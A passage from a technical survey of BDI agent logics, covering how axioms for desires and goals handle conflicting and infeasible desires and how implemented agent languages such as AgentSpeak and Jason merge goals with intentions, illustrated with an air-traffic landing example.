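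4. By necessitation and K, the system desires ¬*s*.
5. It also desires *s*, which D forbids.

The same argument works for any number of desires, so the two axioms and the rule together exclude every finite set of desires that is inconsistent by logic alone.

### Why dropping D is not enough

If D is what forbids conflicting desires, the obvious remedy is to remove it and keep the rest. The result is worse:

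1. Suppose that the agent desires p and desires ¬p.
2. For any statement q at all, p → (¬p → q) is a logical truth.
3. By necessitation, the agent desires p → (¬p → q).
4. By K, since it desires p, it desires ¬p → q.
5. By K again, since it desires ¬p, it desires q.

In a possible-worlds model, an agent desires whatever is true in every world accessible to her. Suppose a researcher wants to play basketball this afternoon but, being tired, also wants not to. She then has no accessible worlds, because there is no world in which she both plays and doesn't play. Any claim about "every accessible world" is therefore true, since there is no counterexample, and the model implies that she desires everything, including that her laboratory burn down.

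Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, describe KARO, a logic that takes action as its central concept. Its desire operator obeys K and necessitation, and the logic places no special constraint on which worlds are desire-accessible. An agent may therefore have contradictory desires, but if it does, it desires everything.

Contradictory desires also affect the agent's goals. A goal in KARO is a state that does not yet hold, that the agent desires, and that it could reach by some sequence of its own actions. Suppose the owner of the white door has tins of red and blue paint, and has contradictory desires about what to do for dinner. A red door and a blue door are then both among her goals, whether or not she cares about the colour. Meyer and colleagues note that their definition is simplified and that one could add a separate operator for goals the agent has explicitly selected.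 That would keep states she has not selected out of her goals, but she would still desire everything.

### How axioms for goals became axioms for desires

The logic that Rao and Georgeff published in 1991 uses an operator called GOAL (unrelated to the programming language of that name) for the desires an agent has chosen. They require these desires to be consistent, and they adopt axioms K and D and the necessitation rule for both goals and intentions. The logic has no operator for desires the agent has not chosen, so it doesn't require those to be consistent.

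In their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff apply the same axioms to *desires*. They write that desires "have to be consistent", a page after the footnote that allows desires to be incompatible. Meyer and colleagues mention that a later paper replaced the operator GOAL with DES. The axioms made sense for chosen goals, and they remained when the operator was renamed.

The 1995 paper also contains a model that can handle incompatible objectives. Before introducing the logic, Rao and Georgeff represent the system's possible futures as a decision tree and label paths through it with the objectives they achieve and, where necessary, the payoffs. One path can carry the label "QF001 at 19:00" and another "QF003 at 19:01", so no path has to carry both. To get from the tree to the logic, they replace probabilities and payoffs with yes-or-no values, so that the system either desires something or does not.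 Under the axioms they then adopt, the system can no longer desire both landings given the separation rule, as the derivation above shows.

The system can consistently hold a weaker pair of desires. Each world in this logic is a tree of possible futures, so the system can desire that landing QF001 at 19:00 be *optional*, meaning that it happens on at least one path, and desire the same for QF003 at 19:01. The two landings can lie on different branches of one tree, so agglomeration produces only a desire to have both options, which is consistent. But the controllers asked for landings, and keeping both options open does not land either aircraft. If the system instead desires that each landing be inevitable, the two desires conflict again.

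In *Formal Methods in DAI*, Rao, Georgeff and Singh write that desires in the philosophical literature can be inconsistent and tend to "tug" the agent in different directions, and that deliberation selects a consistent and achievable subset, usually called goals. They nevertheless make desires logically consistent in their own logic, "as a great simplification".

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), the other founding work of BDI logic, avoid the difficulty by not claiming to describe desires. Their subject is the balance among "beliefs, goals, actions, and intentions". Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the logic with the goal operator renamed "choice". This operator obeys axioms K and D, and the worlds an agent chooses must be among those it believes possible. Meyer and colleagues describe this attitude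 as a desire the agent has already filtered by its beliefs about what it can realise, and remark that the logic somewhat neglects desire as such.

Cohen and Levesque's agents have goals that are consistent given their beliefs, because the worlds they choose are also worlds they believe possible. Suppose the airport system believes that landings are always two minutes apart. No world it believes possible contains both *a* and *b*, so it cannot choose both. D alone would allow this pair, because *a* and *b* are logically consistent. The additional restriction is a realism constraint, an axiom that relates an agent's desires or intentions to what it believes possible.

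However, their goals only need to be consistent over time. As Creel and colleagues state the definition, an agent has an *achievement goal* if it believes something is not yet true and chooses for it to be true later. The owner of the white door can therefore have both a red door and a blue door as achievement goals, as long as she believes she could have one after the other.

### Can the axioms be defended?

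One defence is that the axioms concern desires the agent has already chosen, whatever the operator is called. This works for the 1991 logic and for Cohen and Levesque's, since both present their operator that way. For the 1995 logic, it requires reading "desire" as "goal" throughout, and the logic then cannot represent requests the system is still considering.

That omission matters even after the system has chosen. Suppose it decides to land QF001 at 19:00, gives up landing QF003 at 19:01, and then learns that QF001 has diverted to another airport. The system could go back to the controllers' original request if it had kept it, but a logic of chosen goals no longer represents the request once the system has chosen against it. The axioms allow landing QF003 at 19:01 to become a goal again, but they contain no reason for the system to adopt that goal rather than another.

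Another defence of assuming consistent desires is that every logic relies on idealisations. Agents in these logics desire all the logical consequences of what they desire, which no real agent does, and Rao and Georgeff accept this as a known weakness of possible-worlds logics. If that idealisation is tolerable, perhaps the assumption that desires are consistent is too.

The two idealisations are different, though. More computing power would bring an agent closer to working out every consequence of its desires, but it would not stop the researcher from wanting both to play basketball and to finish her paper when she has time for only one. On Williams's view, conflicting desires, unlike conflicting beliefs, need not involve a mistake for an ideal agent to correct.

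D can still serve as a specification. Singh and colleagues distinguish between a logic that an agent uses in its own reasoning and one that a designer uses to specify the agent and verify its behaviour. For the designer, D is a requirement that the program never hold an inconsistent set of desires. The requirement is reasonable, but adopting the axiom does not make the program comply. If a designer uses D to prove that the airport system behaves well, the proof applies only if the program screens controllers' requests for consistency before recording them as desires.

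### Logics without agglomeration

A logic can let an agent have conflicting desires without desiring everything if it omits the step that combines separate desires into one. In their 1991 paper, Rao and Georgeff mention a tool for this, the logician Brian Chellas's "minimal models", which give up axiom K and the rule of necessitation. They considered it as a partial solution to the problem of agents desiring every logical consequence of their desires, but kept the traditional semantics.

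Minimal models, also called neighbourhood models, replace the single set of accessible worlds with a list of sets. The agent desires p if the set of all the worlds where p is true is on her list. If she wants tea and wants coffee, her list includes the set of worlds where she drinks tea and the set of worlds where she drinks coffee. The worlds where she drinks both form a third set, which need not be on the list. She can even desire p and desire not-p without it following that she desires some unrelated q.

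The simplest version of this logic has very few rules of inference, but a designer can restore some by placing conditions on the list. One such rule is *monotony*, the principle that an agent that desires "p and q" also desires p and desires q. To obtain it, the designer requires that whenever a set is on the list, every set containing it is too. The designer must still leave out K, because K and monotony together imply agglomeration.

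With monotony but without K, D still excludes contradictory pairs and any two logically incompatible desires, such as wanting a door to be red all over and wanting it to be blue all over. It now allows the three airport desires together, because the system cannot combine *a* and *b* into a desire that conflicts with *s*.

| Principles for desire | Desires for p and for ¬p | *a*, *b* and *s* together | Does desiring p and desiring q imply desiring "p and q"? |
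|---|---|---|---|
| K, necessitation and D | Excluded | Excluded | Yes |
| K and necessitation | Allowed, but the agent desires everything | Allowed, but the agent desires everything | Yes |
| Monotony and D | Excluded | Allowed | No |
| Monotony only | Allowed | Allowed | No |

The last row best fits desires as Bratman and Williams understood them. It allows for the researcher who both wants to play and does not want to, and it does not imply that she wants there to be a fire.

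Giving up K and agglomeration blocks ordinary inferences. Suppose that a controller wants QF001 to land at 19:00 and also wants it to be the case that, if QF001 lands then, a gate is free at 19:10. Inferring that he wants a gate to be free at 19:10 requires K, and a system that helps him plan would need this conclusion. Agglomeration is also a normal way to reason about desires. If a researcher wants a quiet office and wants an office with a window, one would normally infer that she would like a quiet office with a window. Beirlaen objects that rejecting every application of agglomeration is too crude for "ought", and the objection is equally fair for desires.

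Some logics also lose monotony. Meyer and colleagues report that Su and others used neighbourhood models for preference to deal with side effects, so that an agent that intends to visit the dentist and believes the visit will hurt need not intend the pain. In this logic, an agent can prefer that flight QF001 land on time and its passengers make their connections without preferring that the passengers make their connections.

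As a compromise, the agent could combine desires whenever the combination is consistent, but its desires could still conflict. The researcher could then desire a quiet office with a window, and no agent would have a single desire for both p and not-p. In the airport example, however, landing QF001 at 19:00 and QF003 at 19:01 is a consistent combination, so the system may desire it. That combination implies that the landings are less than two minutes apart, so by monotony the system also desires that the separation rule be broken, while still desiring that it hold. Similarly, combining the rule with QF001's landing produces a desire that QF003 not land at 19:01, and combining it with QF003's landing produces a desire that QF001 not land at 19:00. To avoid these conflicts, the system must combine only some of its desires, and consistency alone does not determine which.

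## What it means for desires to be feasible

A desire can be consistent with an agent's other desires and still be infeasible. A hiker sheltering under a tree would like the rain to stop, but making that a goal would make no sense because the hiker can't control the weather. It is less clear how feasible a desire has to be before an agent may pursue it, because "feasible" can mean that the agent thinks the desired state is possible, that the agent could in fact bring it about, or that a program has instructions for bringing it about.

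### Choices and unknowns

Rao and Georgeff represent what an agent can choose separately from what it does not know. In their *branching-time* logic, each possible world is a tree of futures whose branches stand for the agent's choices. An agent that is unsure of the facts has several trees, one for each way things might be. They compare this to a decision tree, whose choices become branches within one world and whose chance events become differences between worlds.

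Suppose it is 18:50 and the airport system has no wind reading for QF003's approach. The system believes that two worlds are possible. In one, the air is calm, and the aircraft lands at 19:01 on the path where the system tells it to keep its speed, and later on the path where the system tells it to slow down. In the other, there is a headwind, and the aircraft lands after 19:01 on every path.

An agent believes something if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. The system does not believe that a 19:01 landing is *optional* (true on at least one path), because no path in the headwind tree includes that landing. It also does not believe that the landing is impossible, because a path in the calm tree includes it.

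Cohen and Levesque treat each world as a single line of events. This makes an agent that is free to choose look the same as one that is merely ignorant, because both believe that several lines are possible.

### Four conditions

A desire for p can meet any of these conditions:

- **Not believed impossible.** At least one world the agent believes possible has a path to p. In symbols, ¬BEL(¬optional ◇p).
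- **Believed possible.** Every world the agent believes possible has a path to p: BEL(optional ◇p).
- **Within the agent's abilities.** The agent has a course of action that would in fact bring about p, whatever it believes.
- **Covered by an applicable plan.** The plan library contains a plan for p, and the agent believes that the plan's precondition holds.

The 19:01 landing is *not believed impossible*, but without a wind reading it is not *believed possible*.

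The hiker can desire something that she *believes possible* but that is not *within her abilities*. If she wants the rain to stop by evening and is sure that it will, it stops on every path in every world she believes possible, but she can't make it stop.

An agent can be able to do something without having a plan for it. In *Formal Methods in DAI*, Singh, Rao and Georgeff give the example of an agent that can dial every combination of a safe. It is able to open the safe, because one of those combinations is right, but it does not know how to, because it does not know which one. A BDI program in this position would do nothing unless it had a plan for trying the combinations in turn.

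If an agent has consistent beliefs and believes p is possible, it cannot also believe p is impossible. Apart from this, none of the four conditions guarantees another. For example, an agent may be able to do something it wrongly believes is impossible, and an applicable plan may fail because the agent's belief about its precondition is false.

An agent also cannot always bring about a future that is possible. Singh and colleagues therefore define know-how as being able to *force* a result. In their example, two agents act at once. Either of the first agent's actions could lead to a future it prefers, but the second agent can prevent this whatever the first one does.

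### Three realism constraints

A realism constraint limits an agent's desires based on its beliefs. In their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff compare three such constraints and doubt that any single set of axioms suits every agent.

**Realism** is Cohen and Levesque's constraint:

BEL(p) → GOAL(p)

Every world the agent chooses must be one it believes possible, so whatever is true in all the worlds it believes possible is also true in all the worlds it chooses. The agent therefore cannot desire something it believes will not happen. If it believes ¬p, then ¬p is one of its goals, and because goals must be consistent (axiom D), p cannot be. The constraint also makes goals of things nobody needs to pursue, such as the sunrise for an agent that believes the sun will rise.

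**Strong realism** comes from Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic:

GOAL(optional ◇p) → BEL(optional ◇p)

An agent that wants p to be an option must believe that it is one. Rao and Georgeff ensure this by requiring every world the agent believes possible to contain a goal world, which is the same tree with some branches cut off. Any path in the goal world is also in the full tree, so an option the agent wants must exist in every world it believes possible.

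Rao and Georgeff do not extend this axiom to goals of the form "inevitable ◇p". If they did, an agent could aim to guarantee only what it already believed was bound to happen.

**Weak realism** requires only that at least one world be both wanted and believed possible:

GOAL(p) → ¬BEL(¬p)

The feasibility assumption excludes a desire only if the agent believes that the desired thing is false or, for an option, that the option does not exist.

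The names are not standard. Meyer and colleagues use "strong realism" for both Cohen and Levesque's constraint and Rao and Georgeff's, although they observe that one axiom is more or less the converse of the other.

The table shows how the three constraints apply to the desire that QF003 land at 19:01, leaving QF001 aside. For strong and weak realism, the desire is that the landing be an option.

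| What the system believes about the landing | Realism | Strong realism | Weak realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A headwind has made it impossible | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| A headwind would make it impossible, but there may not be one | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed |
| The system can choose whether it happens | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| It will happen whatever the system does | Required | Allowed | Allowed |

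Strong realism excludes the landing in the second row only because the system has no wind reading, even though wanting the landing would be a good reason to ask for one. *Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) describes an earlier logic by Robert Moore in which an agent can have a goal without knowing how to achieve it, and can act to find out.

In other cases, strong realism allows goals that the agent doesn't know how to achieve. Suppose the safe locks permanently after three wrong attempts. In every world the agent believes possible, some combination is right, and on one branch the agent dials it. The agent therefore believes that opening the safe is an option, and strong realism allows the goal, even though the agent could only guess the combination. The constraint requires that some action work in each world, but that action can differ between worlds.

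### The side-effect problem

Agents need not intend all the expected side effects of what they intend. Wooldridge and Jennings list this among seven properties that Cohen and Levesque, following Bratman, expect of intentions. For example, someone who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that it will hurt does not intend the pain. If she did, she would have to refuse an anaesthetic, because an intention rules out options that are incompatible with it.

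Realism makes this hard to achieve. Let *f* stand for having the filling and *h* for being hurt:

1. The patient believes that the filling will hurt: BEL(f → h).
2. By realism, GOAL(f → h).
3. She has the filling as a goal: GOAL(f).
4. By axiom K, GOAL(h).

The same steps give the airport system a goal about the weather. It believes that QF003 can land at 19:01 only in calm air, so if it chooses that landing as a goal, calm air becomes a goal too.

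Cohen and Levesque claim that agents in their theory still need not intend every side effect they foresee. They build intentions from goals that an agent keeps until it believes they are achieved or impossible. The pain need not be such a goal. If the patient learns that the dentist will numb the tooth, she can drop the pain as a goal and keep the filling. Rao and Georgeff object that this works only if she might stop expecting pain, so the problem remains for a patient who will always believe that fillings hurt.

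Their own solution is to let an agent's goal worlds include some that it does not believe possible. The patient has one goal world in which the filling hurts and another in which it does not. Only what happens in all her goal worlds counts as a goal, so the filling is a goal and the pain is not. She still believes the filling will hurt, so she can decide to take a strong painkiller with her.

This solution deals only with side effects that the agent *believes* will follow. K and the rule of necessitation still make every logical consequence of a goal another goal. Wooldridge and Jennings describe the side-effect problem in this broader form and present it as an objection to the basic possible-worlds treatment of goals.

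### Bratman's asymmetry thesis

Bratman's *asymmetry thesis* is that it is irrational to intend something one believes impossible, but not to intend something without believing that one will succeed. An absent-minded cyclist can reasonably plan to stop at the bookstore even though he may forget, but not if he believes the bookstore has burned down.

A logic that respects the thesis must therefore do two things:

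- exclude INTEND(p) together with BEL(¬p);
- allow INTEND(p) together with ¬BEL(p).

*Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) evaluates both founding logics against these requirements. It finds that Cohen and Levesque's logic captures some aspects of the asymmetry but does not solve all the side-effect problems, while Rao and Georgeff's own logic, with strong realism, solves all of them but captures only a weak form of the asymmetry.

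The missing wind reading shows a limitation of strong realism. The system may intend to make the landing inevitable without believing that it is inevitable, which is the freedom Bratman wants. But strong realism requires the system to believe that the landing is at least an option, and it does not believe this when it does not know about the wind.

Weak realism satisfies the asymmetry thesis and keeps intended results distinct from side effects. Rao and Georgeff reported in 1995 that a system meets both requirements if each pair of its three sets of worlds (those believed possible, desired and intended) shares at least one world. For the dentist's patient, the filling can hurt in the shared world, as long as her desired worlds also include one in which it does not.

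Even weak realism excludes some ordinary desires. If the patient believes that all fillings hurt, she cannot desire a painless one, because no world would then be both desired and believed possible. This is a sensible limit on what she tries to achieve, but most patients would like a painless filling even if they believed it was impossible.

### Feasible separately but not together

When each world is a single line of events, weak realism requires that at least one line the agent believes possible satisfy all of its desires. With branching worlds, different branches can satisfy different desires, so the desires can meet this requirement even if the agent cannot satisfy them all together.

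Let *a* again be the landing of QF001 at 19:00 and *b* the landing of QF003 at 19:01, with the system believing that landings must be two minutes apart. Suppose that the air is calm and that the system has two paths open to it:

| Path | QF001 lands | QF003 lands |
|---|---|---|
| Hold QF003 | 19:00 | 19:02 |
| Hold QF001 | 19:03 | 19:01 |

Here "optional *a*" is true because of the path on which the system holds QF003, and "optional *b*" is true because of the path on which it holds QF001. But "optional (*a* ∧ *b*)" is false, because neither path contains both landings.

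If the system desires only that each landing be optional, its desires are consistent. They also satisfy strong and weak realism, because the system already believes that both options exist. However, it can grant only one of the requests.

If the system instead desires that each landing be inevitable, strong realism does detect the conflict:

1. The system desires "inevitable *a*" and "inevitable *b*".
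2. By agglomeration, it desires that both landings happen on every path.
3. Whatever happens on every path happens on at least one, so it desires "optional (*a* ∧ *b*)".
4. By strong realism, it believes "optional (*a* ∧ *b*)". But it believes that no path contains both landings, and beliefs must be consistent.

The system therefore cannot have both desires. Neither way of recording the requests represents a system that has both desires, knows they conflict and still has to choose between them.

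For intentions, one remedy is to have the agent select whole paths, as in *Formal Methods in DAI*. If the agent intends both *a* and *b*, every path it selects contains both, so as long as it has selected at least one path, some possible future contains both landings. The airport system has no such path, so it cannot intend both. Leask's doctoral thesis *GROVE*, on how BDI agents revise their intentions, similarly defines an agent by constraints and preferences on the possible future executions of its plans.

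An agent may be able to satisfy each of its desires but not all of them together. KARO, the action-based logic that Meyer and colleagues describe, tests separately whether the agent could reach each desired state by its own actions. Someone who can afford a new car or a new kitchen, but not both, passes the test for each.

### Attempting what one doubts

People often have good reason to pursue things they doubt they will achieve, which might seem to count against requiring desires to be feasible. *Formal Methods in DAI* gives the example of a man who wants to win a lottery and intends to buy a ticket, but does not believe he will ever win.

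One reply is that doubting success is different from believing it impossible. This is enough to defend weak realism, which allows the man to want to win as long as he thinks he might. Whether it also defends strong realism depends on how he gets his number, which should not matter. Suppose that each possible draw is a separate world. If the man chooses his own number, every world has a branch on which he picks the winning one, so he believes that winning is an option. If the shop assigns him a number, he cannot win in some worlds, so strong realism excludes his desire, although his chance of winning is the same.

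The designer could avoid this by putting the draw inside the tree. Rao and Georgeff let the success and failure of an action be separate branches, so if winning is treated as one possible outcome of the purchase, every world has a path on which the man wins. Strong realism then allows his desire in both lotteries.

Cohen and Levesque's theory deals less well with agents who doubt that they will succeed. In Meyer and colleagues' slightly simplified version, an agent intends p only if it believes that it can achieve p by its own action. But each world is a single timeline, so the formula for this belief means that the agent believes it *will* perform such an action and that p will follow. The absent-minded cyclist does not believe that he will stop at the bookstore, so by this definition he does not intend to, contrary to the asymmetry thesis. Meyer and colleagues also report that Sadek and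 Bretier replace the belief with a preference that some action of the agent's own eventually lead to p. They made this change to cover cases in which one agent relies on another to complete the task, but it also removes the need to be confident of success.

Another reply to the objection is to separate the doubtful result from the attempt. The man *desires* to win but *intends* only to buy a ticket, which he knows he can do. This works well for lotteries but less well for tasks that may need several attempts. Another of Wooldridge and Jennings's seven properties is that agents track whether their intentions have succeeded and are inclined to try again if they fail. A robot that intends only to *try* to open a jammed door has fulfilled its intention after one push. To determine whether to push again, it also needs a description of the desired result, an open door.

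All three constraints exclude desires for things the agent believes impossible, and neither reply covers such desires. They can still be useful. If a headwind makes it impossible for QF003 to land at 19:01, the controllers' desire for that time is still a reason to prefer 19:03 to 19:20.

The best answer is to apply realism constraints only to goals, as Rao and Georgeff did in 1991. The system can then keep 19:01 as a desire and adopt 19:03 as its goal, if it can store both.

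## How implemented systems merge desires, goals and intentions

Most implemented BDI systems cannot store a desire that differs from the goal they are pursuing. If controllers ask for a landing at 19:01, a typical system records the request as an event, finds a plan that handles such events and starts the plan. It has nowhere to keep the request as a desire while it pursues a landing at 19:03 instead.

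Implemented systems merge goals with intentions. When a system finds a plan for a goal, it starts the plan without separately deciding whether to pursue the goal. The logics of Rao and Georgeff and of Cohen and Levesque, discussed earlier, instead merge desires with goals.

*Simplifying the Development of Intelligent Agents* (Winikoff, Padgham and Harland, 2001) compares the philosophy with the theory and the implemented systems. Philosophers write about desires, while theorists write about goals, which they assume to be a consistent set of desires. In systems such as PRS, dMARS and JACK, events take the place of goals, and running plans that of intentions. The theories do not include events, although the software depends on them.

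A goal in such a program can conflict with other goals, as a desire can, but the system acts on it as if it were an intention.

### What each language stores

According to *BDI Agent Architectures* by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, agent languages represent goals in two ways. A **procedural goal** is something to do, such as "pick up block 1", and the system stores it as an event that triggers plans or as a procedure to run. A **declarative goal** is a state to reach, such as "block 1 is on block 2 and block 2 is on block 3". The system can compare a declarative goal with its beliefs and drop it once the blocks are in place, but a change in beliefs generally does not make it drop a procedural goal. Most languages support only one of the two types.

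| Language | Beliefs | Desires or goals | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | A database of facts | A set of current goals, treated as things to do | A stack of procedures in progress |
| dMARS | Facts about the current state | Events that trigger plans | Stacks of plans in progress |
| AgentSpeak(L) | Facts | Events that trigger plans, and subgoals inside plans | Stacks of plans in progress |
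| Jason | Facts, explicit negations and rules, with optional notes on source and time | As in AgentSpeak(L) | As in AgentSpeak(L) |
| JACK | A relational database or other objects | Events, some of which count as goals | Running plans |
| 3APL (1999) | Facts | Procedures to run | The same procedures while they run |
| 3APL (2004) | Facts | Descriptions of states to reach | Plans for reaching them |

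None of these languages stores desires separately from goals. The later version of 3APL does separate the description of a goal from the plan for reaching it, and Jadex, GOAL and CAN also represent goals more explicitly than AgentSpeak(L) does.

Declarative goals do not by themselves prevent conflicts. De Silva and colleagues report that languages with declarative goals assume each goal is consistent, so an agent cannot have "φ and not φ" as a single goal. Two separate goals may still contradict each other, because the agent can achieve them at different times. This works if one goal is for a door to be red and another is for it to be blue, but not for landings with fixed times. A few research languages do more to handle conflicts. AgentSpeak(RT), for example, gives goals priorities and deadlines. If an agent cannot meet all the deadlines, it uses the priorities to choose a set of goals that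 it can achieve in time.

### Three simplifications for speed

Rao and Georgeff depart from their logic in practice because there is no limit on how long a theorem prover might take to check a system's desires and intentions against the axioms, and the system could not react to anything in the meantime. They therefore suggest using theorem provers only "off-line", to study how a system will behave. For the running system, they make three simplifications, each of which removes something that a consistency check would need.

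**The system stores only ground facts about the present.** A ground fact contains no variables, such as "QF001 is on approach", so the system can look it up without any reasoning. This excludes general rules, such as the separation rule, and predictions, such as "QF001 will land at 19:00". Instead of that prediction, the programmer can record a present fact, such as "the 19:00 slot is taken".

**The system looks up plans instead of constructing them.** Rao and Georgeff regard a stored plan as a special kind of belief about how to achieve something and when that method is available. In practice, a goal then counts as feasible if an applicable plan covers it. Winikoff and colleagues add that a plan library spares the programmer from describing what each action requires and changes, a task they consider unrealistic for large applications. But without those descriptions, the system cannot predict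 that one plan will undo the work of another.

An intention is a stack of plans. The plan at the bottom responds to the original request, and each plan above it handles a subgoal of the one below. The agent can have several stacks, which may run in parallel, wait for some condition or run in a set order. In the logic, an intention selects whole future paths. The stack represents these paths efficiently because the interpreter works out the steps only as it needs them. As a result, the interpreter may not be able to determine the outcome of two stacks until it has executed much of both.

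### Two landing requests in AgentSpeak

A short program shows how conflicting goals become intentions. It uses Rao's language AgentSpeak(L). *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) gives the general form of an AgentSpeak plan: a goal, the conditions under which the agent may use the plan, and a list of actions. The program below, written for this example, has two beliefs and one plan:

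```
on_approach(qf001).
on_approach(qf003).

+!land(Flight, Time)
    :  on_approach(Flight)
    <- set_speed(Flight, Time);
       clear_to_land(Flight, Time).
```

The symbols `+!` mark a new goal, and words that begin with a capital letter are variables. The condition follows the colon, and the actions follow the arrow. Times are in minutes after midnight, so 19:00 is 1140.

The controllers' requests arrive as two events, one for QF001 at 1140 and one for QF003 at 1141. Suppose the interpreter handles one event per cycle and alternates between its intentions, labelled A and B in the table.

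| Cycle | Event handled | Current intentions | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `+!land(qf001, 1140)` | A | `set_speed(qf001, 1140)` |
| 2 | `+!land(qf003, 1141)` | A and B | `set_speed(qf003, 1141)` |
| 3 | None | A and B | `clear_to_land(qf001, 1140)` |
| 4 | None | B | `clear_to_land(qf003, 1141)` |

In cycle 1, the interpreter matches the event to the plan, sets `Flight` to `qf001` and `Time` to 1140, and finds that QF001 is on approach. Because the request came from outside the agent, the plan starts a new intention. In cycle 2, the interpreter does the same for QF003. It checks each event against the plan's trigger and the agent's beliefs against the plan's condition, but it never compares the two requests with each other. By the end of cycle 4, the agent has cleared both aircraft to land one minute apart.

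Both landing requests went directly from event to intention, so neither landing was a candidate goal that the agent could reject. Adding a belief such as `separation(2)` would change nothing, because the plan doesn't refer to it.

A programmer can add a check. Jason, a Java implementation of AgentSpeak, allows rules among the beliefs, so the program could define "too close" and have the plan record each slot it takes:

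```
too_close(Time) :- slot(Other) & math.abs(Time - Other) < 2.

+!land(Flight, Time)
    :  on_approach(Flight) & not too_close(Time)
    <- +slot(Time);
       set_speed(Flight, Time);
       clear_to_land(Flight, Time).
```

After the plan for QF001 has recorded slot 1140, the plan no longer applies to QF003 at 1141. This prevents the conflict in the trace above, but it has three weaknesses:

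- QF001 gets its slot because its request arrived first. The program does not consider which landing matters more.
- Unless the programmer writes another plan to deal with the refusal, the agent forgets QF003's request. If QF001 then diverts, the agent has no record that anybody wanted 19:01.
- If the agent has other intentions, the interpreter may work on one of those before it records QF001's slot. It could then accept QF003's request in the meantime, so the programmer must also prevent interruptions between the check and the recording.

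### Diagnoses from the field

In *Representation and Reasoning for Goals in BDI Agents*, Thangarajah, Padgham and Harland (2002) say that the consistency of goals is fundamental to the meaning of Rao and Georgeff's logic. They observe that programs based on this logic typically don't represent desires or goals explicitly, and so have no way to check that they are consistent. Their remedy starts by representing a simple class of desires explicitly in the program.

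Morreale, Bonura and colleagues developed PRACTIONIST, a framework for building BDI agents. In *Reasoning about Goals in BDI Agents*, they write that AgentSpeak(L) treats desires or goals as types of event, that 3APL treats them as procedures (which fits its early version), and that intentions are plans in execution. Committing to an end is then the same as carrying out the means, so the agent no longer decides what to achieve separately from how to achieve it.

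Morreale and colleagues say that such a system can no longer determine whether a goal is impossible, already achieved or incompatible with another. An interpreter that tracks only the next step also cannot determine when a single-minded agent should drop its commitment. Even if a headwind makes 19:01 impossible, the AgentSpeak program above still clears QF003 for that time.

The programmer can restore some of this ability by hand. De Silva and colleagues cite Hübner and others, who showed how patterns of Jason plans can give a goal explicit conditions for success and failure. The check then depends on the programmer using the right pattern for every goal that needs it.

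### Can speed and careful programming justify the merger?

There are two main arguments for leaving out the checks: they take too long, and the programmer can make them unnecessary.

The need for speed influenced the design of agent languages. Rao blamed the gap between theory and practice mainly on the complexity of theorem proving and model checking (testing whether a formula holds in a given model of the system) in the BDI logics. *Planning in BDI agents* notes that agent languages have generally avoided constructing plans from scratch because of the computation required, and that both academic and commercial systems have relied on ready-made plans.

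This is a good reason not to run a general theorem prover while aircraft are approaching, but a program can make a much more limited check. To test a new landing time against the separation rule, it only has to compare that time with the others, which takes 79 subtractions for eighty aircraft. Thangarajah and colleagues also report that, in their experiments, keeping desires consistent did not add significantly to the computation. They achieved this by considering only a simple class of desires, so the result does not show that checking arbitrary desires would take little computation.

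The other argument is that the programmer can ensure consistency and feasibility when writing the plan library. If she writes plans only for things the system can do, gives each plan the right precondition and makes sure that the plans do not interfere with each other, the system does not need to repeat this work while it runs.

The air-traffic system OASIS shows how this can succeed. An aircraft can often reach the runway at the desired time in several ways, for example by flying low at full speed. Rao and Georgeff report that the aircraft agents' plans included only the most fuel-efficient trajectories, so an agent never had to weigh fuel against anything else. The sequencer had also made the aircraft's landing times compatible.

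The programmer's guarantee therefore depends on several conditions.

**The requests must already be compatible, or the programmer must foresee the conflicts.** The aircraft agents in OASIS received their times from a single scheduler. If several controllers could send requests directly, nothing would guarantee that those requests were compatible. The programmer also can't rely on inspecting each plan separately. The only plan in the first AgentSpeak program works for either flight and causes a conflict only when the agent uses it for both.

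**Someone must check the plan library again whenever it changes.** Rao and Georgeff count it as an advantage that users can add plans without modifying existing ones. This speeds up development, but a new plan may interfere with an old one even if neither needs rewriting. A library of forty plans has 780 pairs to check, and some conflicts appear only among three or more goals.

**Each plan must remain feasible until it finishes.** A precondition describes the situation when the plan starts. When its plan begins, QF003 may be able to reach the runway by 19:01, but a change in the wind could make that impossible. The programmer has to anticipate this and write a plan that monitors the aircraft's progress.

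Off-line verification could make the guarantee more reliable than inspection by the programmer would. Rao and Georgeff say their logic lets a designer verify an agent if the designer knows how the environment changes and what behaviour to expect. This is most realistic for a system with a fixed set of tasks in a well-understood setting.

It also takes skill to write a good plan library. While teaching and running workshops, Winikoff and colleagues found that a typical developer or final-year student struggles to build good BDI systems. Their students tended to write large plans meant to handle every contingency internally, instead of collections of smaller plans for different situations. This evidence doesn't come from a controlled study, but it is a reason to doubt that programmers will always write consistent and feasible plans.

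### Machine learning has mostly left the gap open

Recent work has added machine learning to many parts of BDI agents, but much less often to the choice between desires. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) reviewed 98 papers on BDI agents and similar systems. Of these, 81 used machine learning to represent beliefs, to plan or both. None used it for option generation, the step that produces possible goals, and only three used it to filter options before they became intentions.

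Like Bratman, Agiollo and Omicini require only intentions to be consistent, but the systems they reviewed often do not store desires and intentions separately. Their survey lists fifteen works in its table of systems that represent desires, although its text counts only six. Thirteen of the fifteen also appear in its table of systems that represent intentions. Some of these use separate modules for desires and intentions, while others encode both in one neural network. Several systems built around a language model have no explicit record of either, and Agiollo and Omicini treat both as implicit in the model's internal state.

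The survey lists checks for conflicts and achievability mainly as directions for future research. One proposal is to represent desires as vectors, lists of numbers that a neural network can process, and detect conflicts from the distance or overlap between them. This would be fast, but similarity doesn't reliably indicate conflict. "Land QF001 at 19:00" and "land QF003 at 19:01" conflict if the separation rule is two minutes but not if it is one minute, and their similarity is the same in both cases. A reliable check would also have to use the rule.

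Language models also weaken the argument that the programmer can guarantee consistency. Of the survey's 62 works on planning, 51 generate plans, many with language models, and only a few of these produce plans in a rigorous symbolic form. If a model writes a plan while the agent is running, no programmer has checked it against the other plans in the library.

### BDI agents that use language models

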